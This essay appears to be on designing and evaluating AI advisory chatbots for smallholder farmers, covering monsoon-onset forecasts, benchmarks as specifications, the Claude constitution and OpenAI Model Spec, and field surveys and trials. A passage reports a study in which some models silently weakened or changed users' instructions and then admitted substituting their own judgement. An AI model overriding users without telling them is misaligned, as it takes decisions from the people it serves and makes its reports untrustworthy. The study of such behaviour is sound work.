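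Proposition 1 is that farmers do at least as well with probabilities as with a yes-or-no message made from them. It assumes that the forecast is *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. In the planting example, it pays to plant when the chance that the rains have started is above 57%, but a farmer with no savings might sensibly wait for 80%. At 70%, that farmer should wait, while one using the 57% threshold should plant. Neither can tell from a text announcing that the rains have started whether the chance is 60% or 95%. The proof also assumes that farmers understand the probabilities, which depends a lot on the wording.

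Proposition 2 gives the conditions under which a forecast harms nobody on average. It must be calibrated and include all the weather information that farmers believe it includes. The invented AI model fails the second condition because it ignores that the rains haven't come. When both conditions hold, a farmer can gain only if the forecast contains something new to that farmer. Even then the farmer may not gain, because the proposition establishes only that new information would help for some set of payoffs. Somebody is likely to benefit only if the group of farmers is large and varied. No forecaster can include every farmer's private knowledge, and the blend only approximates it with public records.

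According to Proposition 3, a trial in one season would not in general measure the average benefit of a forecast, even if researchers could measure farmers' payoffs perfectly, because everyone in the trial gets the same weather. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, and farmers spend $10 each to protect $50 worth of grain. The expected gain per farmer is 0.8 × 50 − 10 = $30. If the flood doesn't come, a trial with a million farmers would instead measure, very precisely, a loss of $10 each. The results from Telangana may overstate the average benefit, because the forecast was right that year and is wrong in about a quarter of years.

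**Proposition 4** is that a forecast can make risk-averse people better off while lowering their average income. Suppose a farmer's wellbeing is the square root of income. Ordinary seed earns 100 in a normal season and 16 in a dry one, and hardy seed earns 64 in either. In one year out of four, the forecast gives a 40% chance of a dry season, and in the other three it gives no chance of one. In the risky year, ordinary seed gives an average wellbeing of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, while hardy seed gives 8. The farmer therefore switches to hardy seed, which raises average wellbeing in that year but lowers average income from 66.4 to 64, so a researcher who measured only income would count the forecast as a failure.

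Since incomes can mislead in these ways, **Proposition 5** is about decisions instead. It keeps the conditions of Proposition 2 and adds that each farmer has a single best choice, so nobody switches between equally good options for no reason. The number of farmers who benefit is then at least the number expected to change a decision after any one forecast. It may be larger, because a farmer who doesn't change plans after this year's forecast may do so after next year's.

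Proposition 6 assumes that researchers can measure both choices and payoffs perfectly. Under that assumption, for any test for an effect on payoffs, there is a test on choices that is at least as good at avoiding both false positives and missed effects. A forecast can affect the harvest only through what the farmer does, and floods, pests and prices add noise after that. The results from Telangana are consistent with this, since the change in land was much easier to detect than any change in profit.

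The last two propositions are convenient for researchers, and they depend heavily on their assumptions. A confident but badly calibrated forecast would change many decisions for the worse, so it makes sense to count changed decisions only after checking the forecast against the record. Chatbot advice seldom has such a record, so it is doubtful that the same test is fair there. Surveys also measure choices imperfectly, as the trials of text messages about lime showed.

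### Thirty-eight million text messages

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted forecasts from the blend to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The state of Odisha also sent them to about a million farmers by recorded call. PxD designed the messages and tested them on farmers, who liked knowing how likely a forecast was to be right.

The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May that year, eight days early, and news reports led many people to expect an early season everywhere. A few days later it stopped moving north for more than two weeks. A farmer in central India who had planted because of the news from Kerala could have lost the seed. The forecasts predicted the pause, and according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), no other forecast available to farmers did.

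The blend's Brier score was about 20% better than the fixed calendar's that year, compared with 5% to 10% in earlier years. The margin grew because the calendar did unusually badly, while the blend was about as accurate as usual. In seven of the areas on the researchers' grid, each roughly 200 km across, the first message went out after the season had started by the agronomists' definition, and the evaluation leaves those areas out.

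The texts cost less than half a cent per farmer. The whole programme, including the forecasting and the message tests, cost about 2.7 cents per farmer, or roughly $1 million in total. Michael Kremer, an economist who worked on the forecasts, told the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth that the forecasts were likely to generate more than $100 for farmers for every dollar the government spent. That would require an average gain of about $2.70 per farmer. The Innovation Commission cites four trials of weather forecasts with gains of $5 to $141 per farmer, so the claim would hold if just over half of the recipients gained $5.

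That is possible, but it is a big assumption. Those trials tested other forecasts, some combined with market prices. In Telangana, a fieldworker explained the forecast in person, with the backing of a research institute that farmers knew and trusted. A text from a ministry may go unread. The Innovation Commission suspects that this happened to messages from Reuters Market Light, which sent Indian farmers up to a hundred a month. Kremer also sits on PxD's board, as the commission's report discloses.

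The follow-up surveys can't show whether the forecasts changed farmers' decisions. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes phone surveys of 4,050 farmers in Bihar and 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh, all in areas that got the messages. These surveys can measure how many farmers remember a forecast and what they think they did because of it, but they have no comparison group of farmers who didn't get the messages. For a further 15,000 interviews in Odisha, PxD deliberately oversampled farmers who had answered and listened to its calls the year before, so the raw answers would make the service look more popular than it was.

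PxD ran one randomised comparison, with 2,058 farmers in Odisha. Farmers in 57 blocks (subdivisions of a district) got the forecast by call and text, and those in 61 blocks got it by text only. The difference between the two groups measures the effect of adding a call, but not the value of the forecast itself, because both groups received it.

Farmers seem to like the forecasts. PxD's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that after a 2024 pilot that reached 9.45 million people, 90% of those surveyed found the information useful for planting decisions. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, switched to more lucrative crops in 2025 because the message suggested the season would be long enough. But the soil sensor trial in Pakistan showed that user satisfaction is weak evidence, and Tiwari's account is weaker because it is a single case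 that the programme's own partners chose to feature.

### The forecasts since then

The India Meteorological Department has since launched its own forecast, which combines conventional models with AI. Every Wednesday it predicts the monsoon's progress in each block up to four weeks ahead. Blocks are far smaller than the areas in the 2025 forecasts, so the predictions could be more useful where the rains reach neighbouring valleys at different times. A minister quoted in Outlook Business puts the error at around four days, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how far ahead the forecasts were made and what farmers would have guessed.

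Aitken and colleagues planned to post the blend's forecasts publicly during the 2026 season, as they had in 2025. Posting each forecast when it is made stops anyone from quietly improving it after the rain has fallen. The farmer in the planting example needs to know whether a wet spell will give way to a long dry one. The first benchmark mostly filtered out these false starts, but some of the same researchers have since returned to them. Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, report that the models have some ability to predict false starts up to 30 days ahead, though they are again overconfident when they give high probabilities.

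The 2026 monsoon was harder for farmers. It came late and weak, with nearly 38% less rain than normal in June, according to *Kharif 2026* (2026), a blog post by Cropin, a company that sells crop forecasts. By early July, farmers had sown about a fifth less land than a year before. A warning is most useful in a year like this because it is most likely to change what farmers do.

### Why the monsoon suits this method

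The start of the monsoon is an unusually convenient event to forecast. It happens every year, rain gauges record it, and India has 124 years of records. Millions of farmers are waiting for the same event, which lets them share the cost of a forecast, and they have time to change their plans. The most important thing they already know is that the rains haven't come yet, and because this is public, a forecaster can take it into account.

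The rains also come on the same day whatever the farmer does, so a developer can check every forecast. But if a farmer follows advice about fertiliser, nobody sees what the field would have produced without the fertiliser, so the developer can't test the advice against old weather data and has to run field trials. The same is true of advice about thinning maize or choosing a treatment for caterpillars.

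Market prices break another of the assumptions, that one farmer's choice does not affect another's income. Suppose an adviser tells every farmer in a district that maize will fetch the most in March. If they all store their crop and sell it then, the March price will fall and make the forecast wrong. The propositions no longer apply in this case.

Other decisions come up so rarely that the developer has little chance to find out how often the advice is right. A coffee grower may replace the trees only once or twice in a lifetime, and by the time anyone can tell whether the advice was good, the system that gave it will no longer be in use. The value of information can still be high for such a decision, but the developer would have to rely on expert judgement and old plantation records.

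Sometimes the decision is suitable but the forecast isn't good enough. A season's total rainfall matters to farmers at least as much as its starting date, and India has long published a national forecast of it. Burlig and colleagues cite research that found this forecast is uncorrelated with actual rainfall in much of the country. A farmer in those areas should ignore it, just as the farmer in the planting example should ignore a forecast that is right half the time.

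## Specifying what the system should do

Once the cooperative's developer has chosen which decisions to work on, the next step is to write the specification, which people can use to train, instruct or judge the system. If a team keeps changing its system to raise its score on a benchmark, that benchmark is its specification, even if no one intended that and the team sees no need to write one.

### How a test becomes a specification

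Digital Green's farm chatbot is a clear example because Singh and colleagues built their training and test data from the same set of expert-corrected answers. They used three-quarters of the questions for training, an eighth for checking progress and an eighth for the final test. They trained the model to answer each farmer's question with the golden facts for it, then scored it on questions it hadn't seen.

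The expert who corrects an answer sees the farmer's question but doesn't know how much money the farmer has, and so answers only the question asked. The model learns to imitate the expert. When the team compares two versions, it has a reason to keep the one that scores higher for accuracy. After a few rounds, the system is good at listing what an expert would list, but nobody has worked on anything else, including whether the farmer should buy the fertiliser at all. The team set out to help farmers but used accuracy as a stand-in for help because it could score accuracy.

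This kind of test also favours facts that reviewers agree on. Digital Green's reviewers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time about doses and application rates, but less often about choices such as organic or chemical treatment. A team that wants undisputed reference answers will therefore collect many about doses. Singh and colleagues also trained the model to give precise values rather than "hedged ranges". Their complaint that untrained models give useless advice such as "apply fertilizer appropriately" is fair. But a farmer deciding whether to buy fertiliser needs to know how uncertain the harvest is, and a model trained to leave out hedges may not mention that uncertainty.

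A reply that is just one well-chosen question contains no golden facts, so its recall is zero, the same as for a reply about the wrong crop.

The choice of test can even change which version of a system looks better. The team also scored GPT-4o Mini on two general measures of accuracy, before and after the extra training. FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, fell from 0.72 to 0.68. RAGAS, which checks whether an answer sticks to the documents the system has looked up, fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The score on golden facts rose by almost 15 points. Golden facts are surely the better guide to growing rice in Bihar, but a team relying on FActScore would have rejected the version Digital Green preferred and given farmers the other one.

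The trained model's score for relevance to the question fell from 94.4% to 87.5%, which fits the argument less neatly. So the model learned to recite what experts say about the topic more than to answer the question asked, and such a recital is even further from the decision the farmer has to make.

### Where the argument is weak

Developers usually do more than tune a system to one score. Digital Green passes the golden facts to a second model, with written instructions to turn them into a friendly message and add safety precautions. With the best of three small models in this role, the safety score rose from 3.44 to 4.10 out of 5, although another AI model did the scoring. The reviewers also had a written rule to exclude any answer that recommended a banned pesticide.

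The team also used human ratings. The four agronomists chose between replies based on correctness, completeness, specificity, relevance and clarity, but not affordability, and they had no more information about a farmer's cash than the benchmark contained. Human ratings avoid the problem only if the raters know what decision the user faces. Farmers would know, but they can't always judge the science, as the worker who praised the advice about neem oil showed.

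A benchmark can also be a good specification. The monsoon benchmark was designed around the decision to plant, so tuning a model to it would probably have made the forecasts more useful. The argument therefore applies mainly to tests that grade a single reply against a fixed answer.

Finally, the general-purpose models that many chatbots run on also have specifications. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, to produce example data and to rank the model's responses. A farm chatbot that runs on such a model therefore has some definition of helpfulness built in before anyone gives it golden facts.

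### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, lists five things for Claude to consider when someone asks for help. The first is the user's immediate desire, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Somebody who asks for a word that means happy probably wants several to choose from, but somebody who asks for help with the flow of an essay doesn't want its argument changed. The second is the final goal behind the request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out any other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them. The other three are the standards that users take for granted, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their long-term wellbeing.

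Askell and colleagues give some guidance for when these conflict. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way. Claude should care about wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, and the latest version is dated 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants its models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The first of the new version's five main values is faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

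Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes at length the passage that matters most for an adviser. It warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, and equally against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user might later regret an angry email, for example, the model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat a prediction about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI took a similar position on its own aims before the October revision, when *Our approach to the Model Spec* described benefiting humanity as the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

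The two companies broadly agree that a farmer who asks how much fertiliser to use should be told the amount, along with anything she would obviously want to know before buying it, and that she should make the decision. Mowshowitz thinks the documents differ mainly in method, since OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples in the Spec are too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases, because several considerations all support the same answer. A farmer with little money and an uncertain season is a hard case, and a developer can't expect a general document to settle it.

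Neither company promises that its models behave as described. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Some models often change a user's instructions without saying so. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, measured how often 15 models weakened or altered instructions without mentioning it across the same 145 business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the user had already negotiated. The rate was 42.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. On legal tasks, it was about 71% for the two Claude models and about 20% for the others. AlShikh then challenged the Claude models on 65 of these changes, and in about three-quarters of those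 cases the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement.

Anthropic's rule about objecting and then doing it the user's way covers this situation almost exactly, yet Anthropic's models broke it far more often than the other models did. The evidence comes from only one set of tasks, which each model tried once, and drafting contracts isn't much like advising farmers. But it is good evidence that paternalism is a real risk with current models, and that a written principle doesn't remove it. An AI farm adviser could similarly lower a dose without telling the farmer, because it assumes she is poor. She would think she had the standard recommendation, and might blame the seed when the harvest was small.

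### Asking before answering

A model can request clarification when it lacks information. OpenAI's approach leaves most of the judgement to the model. According to Mowshowitz, the company wants its models to cover every reasonable reading of an ambiguous request if they can, to check with users who might not stand by a request on reflection, and otherwise to seek clarification as needed.

Recent experiments suggest that models ask too few questions unless someone tells them to ask, and that even then they don't always ask the right ones. The July 2026 test with scripted patients showed both problems. Krishi Sathi, the chatbot for grape and onion growers, asks reliably, but only for the details on its list. A general instruction to ask seems to affect whether a model asks, but the designer still has to work out which questions it should ask. The column of deciding facts in the cooperative's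 table of decisions was meant for this.

Training can make a model less likely to ask users questions. Digital Green's training pairs consist of a question and a list of facts, so none of them includes a reply that asks a question. A team could add pairs of conversations that start with the same words but should end in different advice. For example, two farmers might send an identical message about fertiliser when one has savings and the other doesn't. The team would score the advice at the end of each conversation instead of the first reply. A model that never asked would get at least one of the two wrong unless its answer covered both cases.

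Each question also gives the user a chance to leave. If one farmer in ten gives up at each question, 90% remain after one question, 73% after three and 59% after five. Farmers with a worn-out keypad or a borrowed phone are probably more likely to give up than those with a new smartphone, so a long list of questions could drive away the people with the least access to other advice.

The true drop-out rate will vary between text and voice and from place to place. Developers can measure it by randomly giving some users the question and others an immediate answer, then comparing how many stay to the end and how long they take.

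### How much urea?

A farmer asks a chatbot how much urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, to put on her half-hectare of maize. The standard answer for her plot is one 50 kg bag. But the rains are late, and the bag costs $30, which is all the cash she has until the harvest. The shop has urea this week but will probably run out before it rains. She asked how much to apply, but she has to decide whether to spend her last money on a crop that may fail. (The figures are invented.)

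If the rains come within two weeks, the bag adds $75 to the value of her harvest. If they don't, it adds nothing. For a farmer with savings, the average gain is 75*p* − 30, where *p* is the chance of rain in time, so the bag is worth buying if *p* is above 40%. A farmer who spends her last cash has more to lose. If the rains fail, she will have to borrow to buy food, which costs her another $20. She gains $45 if it rains and loses $50 if it doesn't, so she breaks even when

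45*p* = 50(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 50/95, or about 53%.

Suppose the chance of rain is 50%. A farmer with savings should buy the bag, because she would gain $7.50 on average. A farmer on her last $30 should keep the money, because she would lose $2.50 on average by buying. This is a reason to give people probabilities when their circumstances differ. The probability also has to account for the rains already being late, as the baseline from Aitken and colleagues does.

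The chatbot could respond in four ways.

The system could answer literally and tell the farmer to use one bag of urea. It could give the same answer but add that the bag pays for itself only if rain comes in time, that the chance of this is about even, and that she may do better to keep the money if it is her last. It could first ask whether she will need the money before the harvest. Or it could decide for her and tell her not to buy urea this season.

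To compare these, suppose 100 farmers send the same message, 40 with savings and 60 on their last $30. Assume that everyone who gets only the dose buys the bag. When the chatbot names the deciding fact, the farmers with savings still buy, and four-fifths of the others keep their money. Farmers who leave the chat because it asks them a question buy nothing.

| What the chatbot does | Average gain per farmer |
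|---|---|
| Answers literally | $1.50 |
| Answers and names the deciding fact | $2.70 |
| Asks first, and nobody leaves | $3.00 |
| Asks first, and one in ten leaves | $2.70 |
| Asks first, and one in four leaves | $2.25 |
| Tells everyone not to buy | $0 |

Asking gives the best advice, but it beats naming the deciding fact only if fewer than 10% of farmers leave (1 − 2.70/3.00). The two are so close because the farmer already knows how much money she has. If the chatbot tells her the chance of rain and why it matters, she can do the rest herself. A question is more useful when the possible answers are too many or too complicated to cover in a sentence or two, as with the patient who had skipped a dose of insulin.

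A golden-facts test would rank these replies very differently, with the literal answer first because it contains only the dose. The second reply would lose precision because its extra sentences about rain and money probably aren't on the list of facts, and the question would score zero.

None of the four replies mentions a much better plan. If the farmer could still buy urea after the rain starts, she should keep her $30 until then. She would gain $45 if it rained and lose nothing if it didn't, an average of $22.50, whether or not she had savings. The most useful fact to know is therefore whether the shop will still have urea. Someone who designed the chatbot around cash would have missed this, but an agronomist who knew the district might think of it at once. The chatbot doesn't need to ask about it either, because it can advise her to wait if she expects to find urea later.

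One could reasonably object that the farmer asked for a dose and her savings are none of the chatbot's business. She may have already made up her mind, or a relative may be sending money. This is a strong objection to prescribing, which denies her the answer she wanted because of a guess about her life. It is weak when the chatbot gives her the dose and also names the deciding fact, since she only has two more sentences to read and can ignore them. Leaving the facts out also relies on a guess about her, because it assumes she has already thought about the rain.

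### Six clauses

A developer could turn this into instructions for the system. These six would suit a farm adviser and would need little change for a small-business one:

1. If a recommendation costs money, give the local price and the best alternative that costs nothing. Don't guess what the user can afford.
2. If the right choice depends on something nobody knows yet, give the chances from a tested forecast, or admit that you have none. Explain when each option would be better and let the user choose. If you disagree with the choice, say so once and then help with it.
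3. If a sentence or two can cover the likely cases, answer straight away. Otherwise ask one question, which the user can probably answer and which could change your advice. If the user doesn't reply to it, give the advice that would do least harm if it were wrong.
4. Refer the user to a person if a mistake could cause lasting harm and you can't check the facts that matter. Give a number that works and explain what to tell the person who answers. In an emergency, do this first.
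5. If nothing the user can do would improve the result, tell them so, advise them not to spend money on it, and record the case for the developer.
6. If the operator earns money from a recommendation, disclose that in the same message and include an option that the operator doesn't sell. Never change a dose, a product or the user's own instructions without telling them.

Some of these clauses are easy to score. A program can check whether a message that recommends a spray includes a price, and AlShikh's method of comparing the instruction with the result would catch many unannounced changes. For the second clause, a team can compare the stated chances of rain with how often it rained.

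The third and fifth clauses depend on judgement. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that judgement adapts to new situations "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". They favour firm rules when mistakes are very costly, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when people would exploit a lack of rules. A farm adviser could likewise follow a fixed rule for pesticide doses and use judgement about whether to mention the rain.

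A clause that is hard to score is still worth having, because the team can test it with well-chosen cases. Pairs of farmers who send the same message but need different advice would test the third clause. For the fifth, the team could include cases where nothing would help, such as the potato farmer who can sell only to one middleman, to catch a system that always recommends something. It could also include cases where a cheap remedy exists, such as crushing armyworm eggs by hand, to catch a system that too readily concludes nothing will help.

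Once the team tunes the system to these scores, the clauses can go wrong in the same way as the golden facts. A chatbot could get full marks on the first two clauses by adding a price and a standard warning about rain to every message, without helping anyone. The team will have to keep reading real conversations and change the cases when the system learns to satisfy them without being useful.

The fourth clause is narrow because referrals are an easy way to avoid blame. Askell and colleagues discuss a similar rule, always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. They worry that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person would come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs. In farming, referrals are often impossible to follow, because extension agents are so scarce that telling a farmer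 to consult her local one may amount to refusing to answer. But a farmer who has swallowed pesticide does need a referral, to a poison line or a clinic, and a chatbot should give it before asking about the label.

An operator has most reason to leave out the sixth clause. Cole and Fernando point out that input dealers may gain from recommending the wrong product or too high a dose. In their trial, farmers with access to the phone service relied less on dealers for pesticide advice. A dealer who runs a chatbot could win that influence back, and farmers might trust the chatbot more than the dealer because it doesn't look like a salesman. In the urea example, the literal answer sells the most bags, so such an operator gains from it. The operator would only have to keep the chatbot from mentioning the rain, not make it lie, since one bag is the correct dose.

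The companies' documents give limited protection against this. Anthropic wants Claude to respect an operator's right to make "reasonable product decisions" without justifying them. Recommending the shop's own brand of urea may well count as reasonable, but hiding the commission is much harder to defend. OpenAI lets developers direct their applications within limits it sets, and most of the Spec's rules are defaults that developers and users can change. A funder or someone else outside the business may therefore have to insist on disclosure, for example as a condition of a grant.

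Keeping sellers out altogether would be a mistake, because the Tanzanian farmers needed both advice and a way to get fertiliser, and a dealer's chatbot can at least find out whether the product is in stock. An outside tester can check whether the advice is honest by sending the same farmer's question many times while randomly changing the operator's stock list. If the chatbot recommends more urea or mentions the late rains less often when the shop has urea to sell, the operator's interests are affecting the advice.

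## Testing whether the system helps

A system can meet its specification perfectly and still leave its users no better off. Some tests of whether it helps take an afternoon and others take two years, so it makes sense to start with the quicker ones.

The Agency Fund, a non-profit funder, developed a framework that sorts these tests into four levels. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, describes it with worked examples. The current version is the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which draws on 30 experts in computer science, economics and development.

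| Level | Typical test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Experts score replies to a fixed set of questions | Answers to questions like these are mostly correct and safe | Whether anyone needs them |
| 2. Product | The team counts who signs up and who comes back | People find the system worth their time | Whether they understand the advice or act on it |
| 3. User | Researchers compare what people know and do with and without the system | The system changes decisions | Whether the new decisions are better |
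| 4. Impact | A randomised trial measures income, harvests or health | This version helped these people, on average, at that time | Whether it will help elsewhere, in another season or after an update |

AI products can pass the last test. Abrol and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Letrus, which gives Brazilian students feedback on their essays. Students who used it wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests. The state that had tested Letrus then extended it to all its schools.

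### Checking answers and watching users

For the first level, the Center for Global Development suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 test questions, a pass mark that the team sets in advance, and at least one measure of safety. A test of that size can catch a bad system, but passing it isn't enough to show that a system is good. A system that gives a dangerous answer one time in fifty has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of answering 50 questions without giving a dangerous answer.

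At the second level, the minimum is to count how many people use the product once and how many use it repeatedly, then try to improve those figures with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* gives examples from Farmer.Chat, Digital Green's chatbot for farmers. When Digital Green removed a long registration form, 21% more people completed sign-up. When a phone company stopped charging for the data the chatbot used, farmers sent 31% more questions. People who looked at the chatbot's picture stories stayed longer, but they may have been confused rather than interested.

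Developers can easily miss a problem between these two levels. A team could have accurate answers and loyal users but never check whether those users understand what they read, which is where the medical chatbots failed. One inexpensive check is to sit with thirty farmers while they ask their own questions, then have each one explain what they would now do and why.

Researchers have been testing Farmer.Chat with users in India and Kenya. According to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, early observations suggest that farmers engage most when advice fits their crop's growth stage, the local weather and the inputs they can get. They also trust advice more when it agrees with their own experience and what other advisers have told them. This makes trust a poor measure of usefulness, because advice that confirms what a farmer already believes is the least likely to change a decision.

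### What 450 satisfied farmers can show

In July and August 2025, researchers phoned Kenyan farmers for 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). Digital Green supplied a list of 7,131 people who had used the chatbot at least once since January. The researchers picked names at random and interviewed 450 people for about 40 minutes each.

The farmers rated the chatbot highly. Its net promoter score was 63, compared with 35 for farm advice services across East Africa. In the previous 30 days, 70% had applied some of its advice. Nearly all (96%) felt their farming had improved because of it, and 78% credited it with a "much better" season.

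Only 19% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part. 60 Decibels puts the margin of error at about 4 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error, not the difference between people who agree to an interview and people who don't. Of those interviewed, 70% had applied advice, but the share among everyone the researchers tried to reach could be anywhere from 13% (0.19 × 0.70), if none of the others had applied any, to 94%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but people who like an app are probably more willing to spend 40 minutes talking about it. Among those interviewed, 72% were men and half had been to university or a polytechnic, so the survey also shows little about farmers with less schooling.

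The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. The interviewers asked whether the season had been better or worse *because of* the chatbot, so farmers had to guess how it would have gone without it. If the rains were good, neighbours who hadn't used the chatbot would have had a better season too.

One experiment shows how misleading such reports can be. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies with a version that had no instructions to give advice. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group.

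Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the advice sessions with the whole 75.6% instead of the 16-point difference between the groups. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the hobby chatbot may have offered a few tips that people did follow. The advice changed what people did, or at least what they reported doing, but Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being compared with people who talked about hobbies.

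The Kenyan survey included one clever check on what farmers reported. Digital Green gave the researchers each person's last three questions and the chatbot's replies. The interviewers saw only the questions, so they couldn't prompt anyone with the right answer. They asked farmers whether they remembered each question and what they had done about it, and the researchers later compared the farmers' answers with the chatbot's replies.

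Of the 450 farmers interviewed, 432 remembered a question, and about two-thirds of those had done something because of the reply. The researchers compared 282 of these actions with the chatbot's advice and judged that 39% matched it fully, 41% partly and 20% not at all. So about a quarter of the farmers interviewed did what the chatbot had recommended, and roughly another quarter did so in part.

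This is much better evidence than a satisfaction score, but a match between the advice and what a farmer did doesn't show that the chatbot changed anything. One farmer asked whether to spray vegetables in the morning or the evening, was told that both were fine, and sprayed in the morning. Another asked how many meals a day a dairy cow needs and was told two or three. The farmer then raised the cows' feed from 50 kg a day to 70 kg, added young maize plants, and got 22 litres of milk instead of 18. The survey didn't record whether the extra milk was worth more than the extra feed.

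Among the 137 farmers who hadn't applied any advice, 71% said they planned to. Only 19% mentioned money and 7% mentioned supplies, far fewer than in the AIEP survey. Some farmers may have said they planned to apply the advice as a polite way to avoid explaining why they hadn't.

The survey's public summary is headlined *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*. In an article written with Digital Green's chief executive, the Center for Global Development argues more carefully that reports like these can't replace a randomised trial but can help to justify paying for one, which seems right.

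*Pezego-HITL* (2026) studies a Ghanaian system in which extension officers check the AI's drafts, and it draws a much bolder conclusion from weaker evidence. Most of the 36 farmers surveyed estimated that the system had saved most of their crop, and the paper presents this as proof of a "direct positive impact on farmers' livelihoods". But the farmers couldn't know how much they would have lost without the system.

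### When a changed decision is good evidence

A randomised trial that measured what farmers do would supply the missing comparison group. It would also be much cheaper than one that measured harvests or income, so it matters whether a change in farmers' decisions is enough to show that people benefited.

For weather forecasts, Aitken and colleagues proved that it is, provided that the forecast is calibrated, farmers understand it, it includes everything they think it does, and nobody is choosing between equally good options. A chatbot that answers questions about pests and fertiliser can break all of these conditions.

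Poor calibration is the most serious problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes tests in which a model's confidence had little to do with whether it was right. Models gave some wrong answers almost no chance of being correct when a user proposed them, but up to a 60% chance when the same answers appeared as their own.

Suppose a chatbot diagnoses a crop disease and recommends a spray. Spraying gains the farmer $10 if the diagnosis is right and loses $20 if it is wrong, so spraying is worthwhile only if the diagnosis has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. The chatbot gives its diagnosis a 90% chance of being right. A farmer who believes this expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = $7, and sprays. But if diagnoses like this are right only 60% of the time, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −$2. If a hundred farmers spray only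 because of the chatbot, they lose about $200 in total, but a researcher who measured help by counting changed decisions would record all of them as helped.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that rewording the answers models were least confident about to sound less certain did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This was because the models were often confident in answers that were wrong.

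TechSpot's *Farmer trusted AI after it gave good advice* (2026) describes a 67-year-old farmer in China who had come to rely on a chatbot after getting good advice from it. The chatbot then recommended mixing weedkillers with other chemicals, and the farmer lost 25 acres of crops. One case can't show how often this happens. But a survey before the loss would have found a satisfied user who acted on the advice, and a count of changed decisions would have included the one that led to the crop loss.

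The other conditions fail in more ordinary ways. A farmer may know the bottom of the field floods, assume the chatbot's advice accounts for it, and plant there because the chatbot recommended planting. Crop selection made up 27% of the actions in the Kenyan survey, and some farmers may have switched between varieties that do equally well, which changes a decision without helping anyone.

People don't believe everything a chatbot tells them, which gives them some protection. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it gave bad reasons. But a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In the British experiment, people were about as likely to report following advice when the consequences were serious as when they were trivial.

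A trial can show that an AI system changed decisions without showing whether it helped. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointment, during a month with more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it mentioned antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. The share of patients who got a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points, from 23%.

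The decisions clearly changed in the direction the chatbot favoured, but it is unknown whether patients were better off. Doctors in China often overprescribe these drugs, so fewer prescriptions may be a good thing, but some patients may have missed a drug they needed or paid for an unnecessary test. Total spending stayed the same. Patients with the chatbot were slightly less likely to come back within two weeks, but that could be chance, or they may have gone elsewhere. Chen and colleagues decline to judge whether the overall effect was good or bad.

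A developer can still use changed decisions as evidence that the system helps if other evidence shows that the change is beneficial. For example, if field trials in the district show that lime raises profits on acid soil, then getting more farmers with acid soil to buy lime is good evidence of benefit. If nobody has tested the advice locally, the developer needs to measure outcomes.

### How many farmers a trial needs

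Outcomes take far more people to measure. Researchers usually design a trial to have 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real, with the 5% threshold for significance. For a difference in averages between two equal groups, the number of people needed is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gain)²

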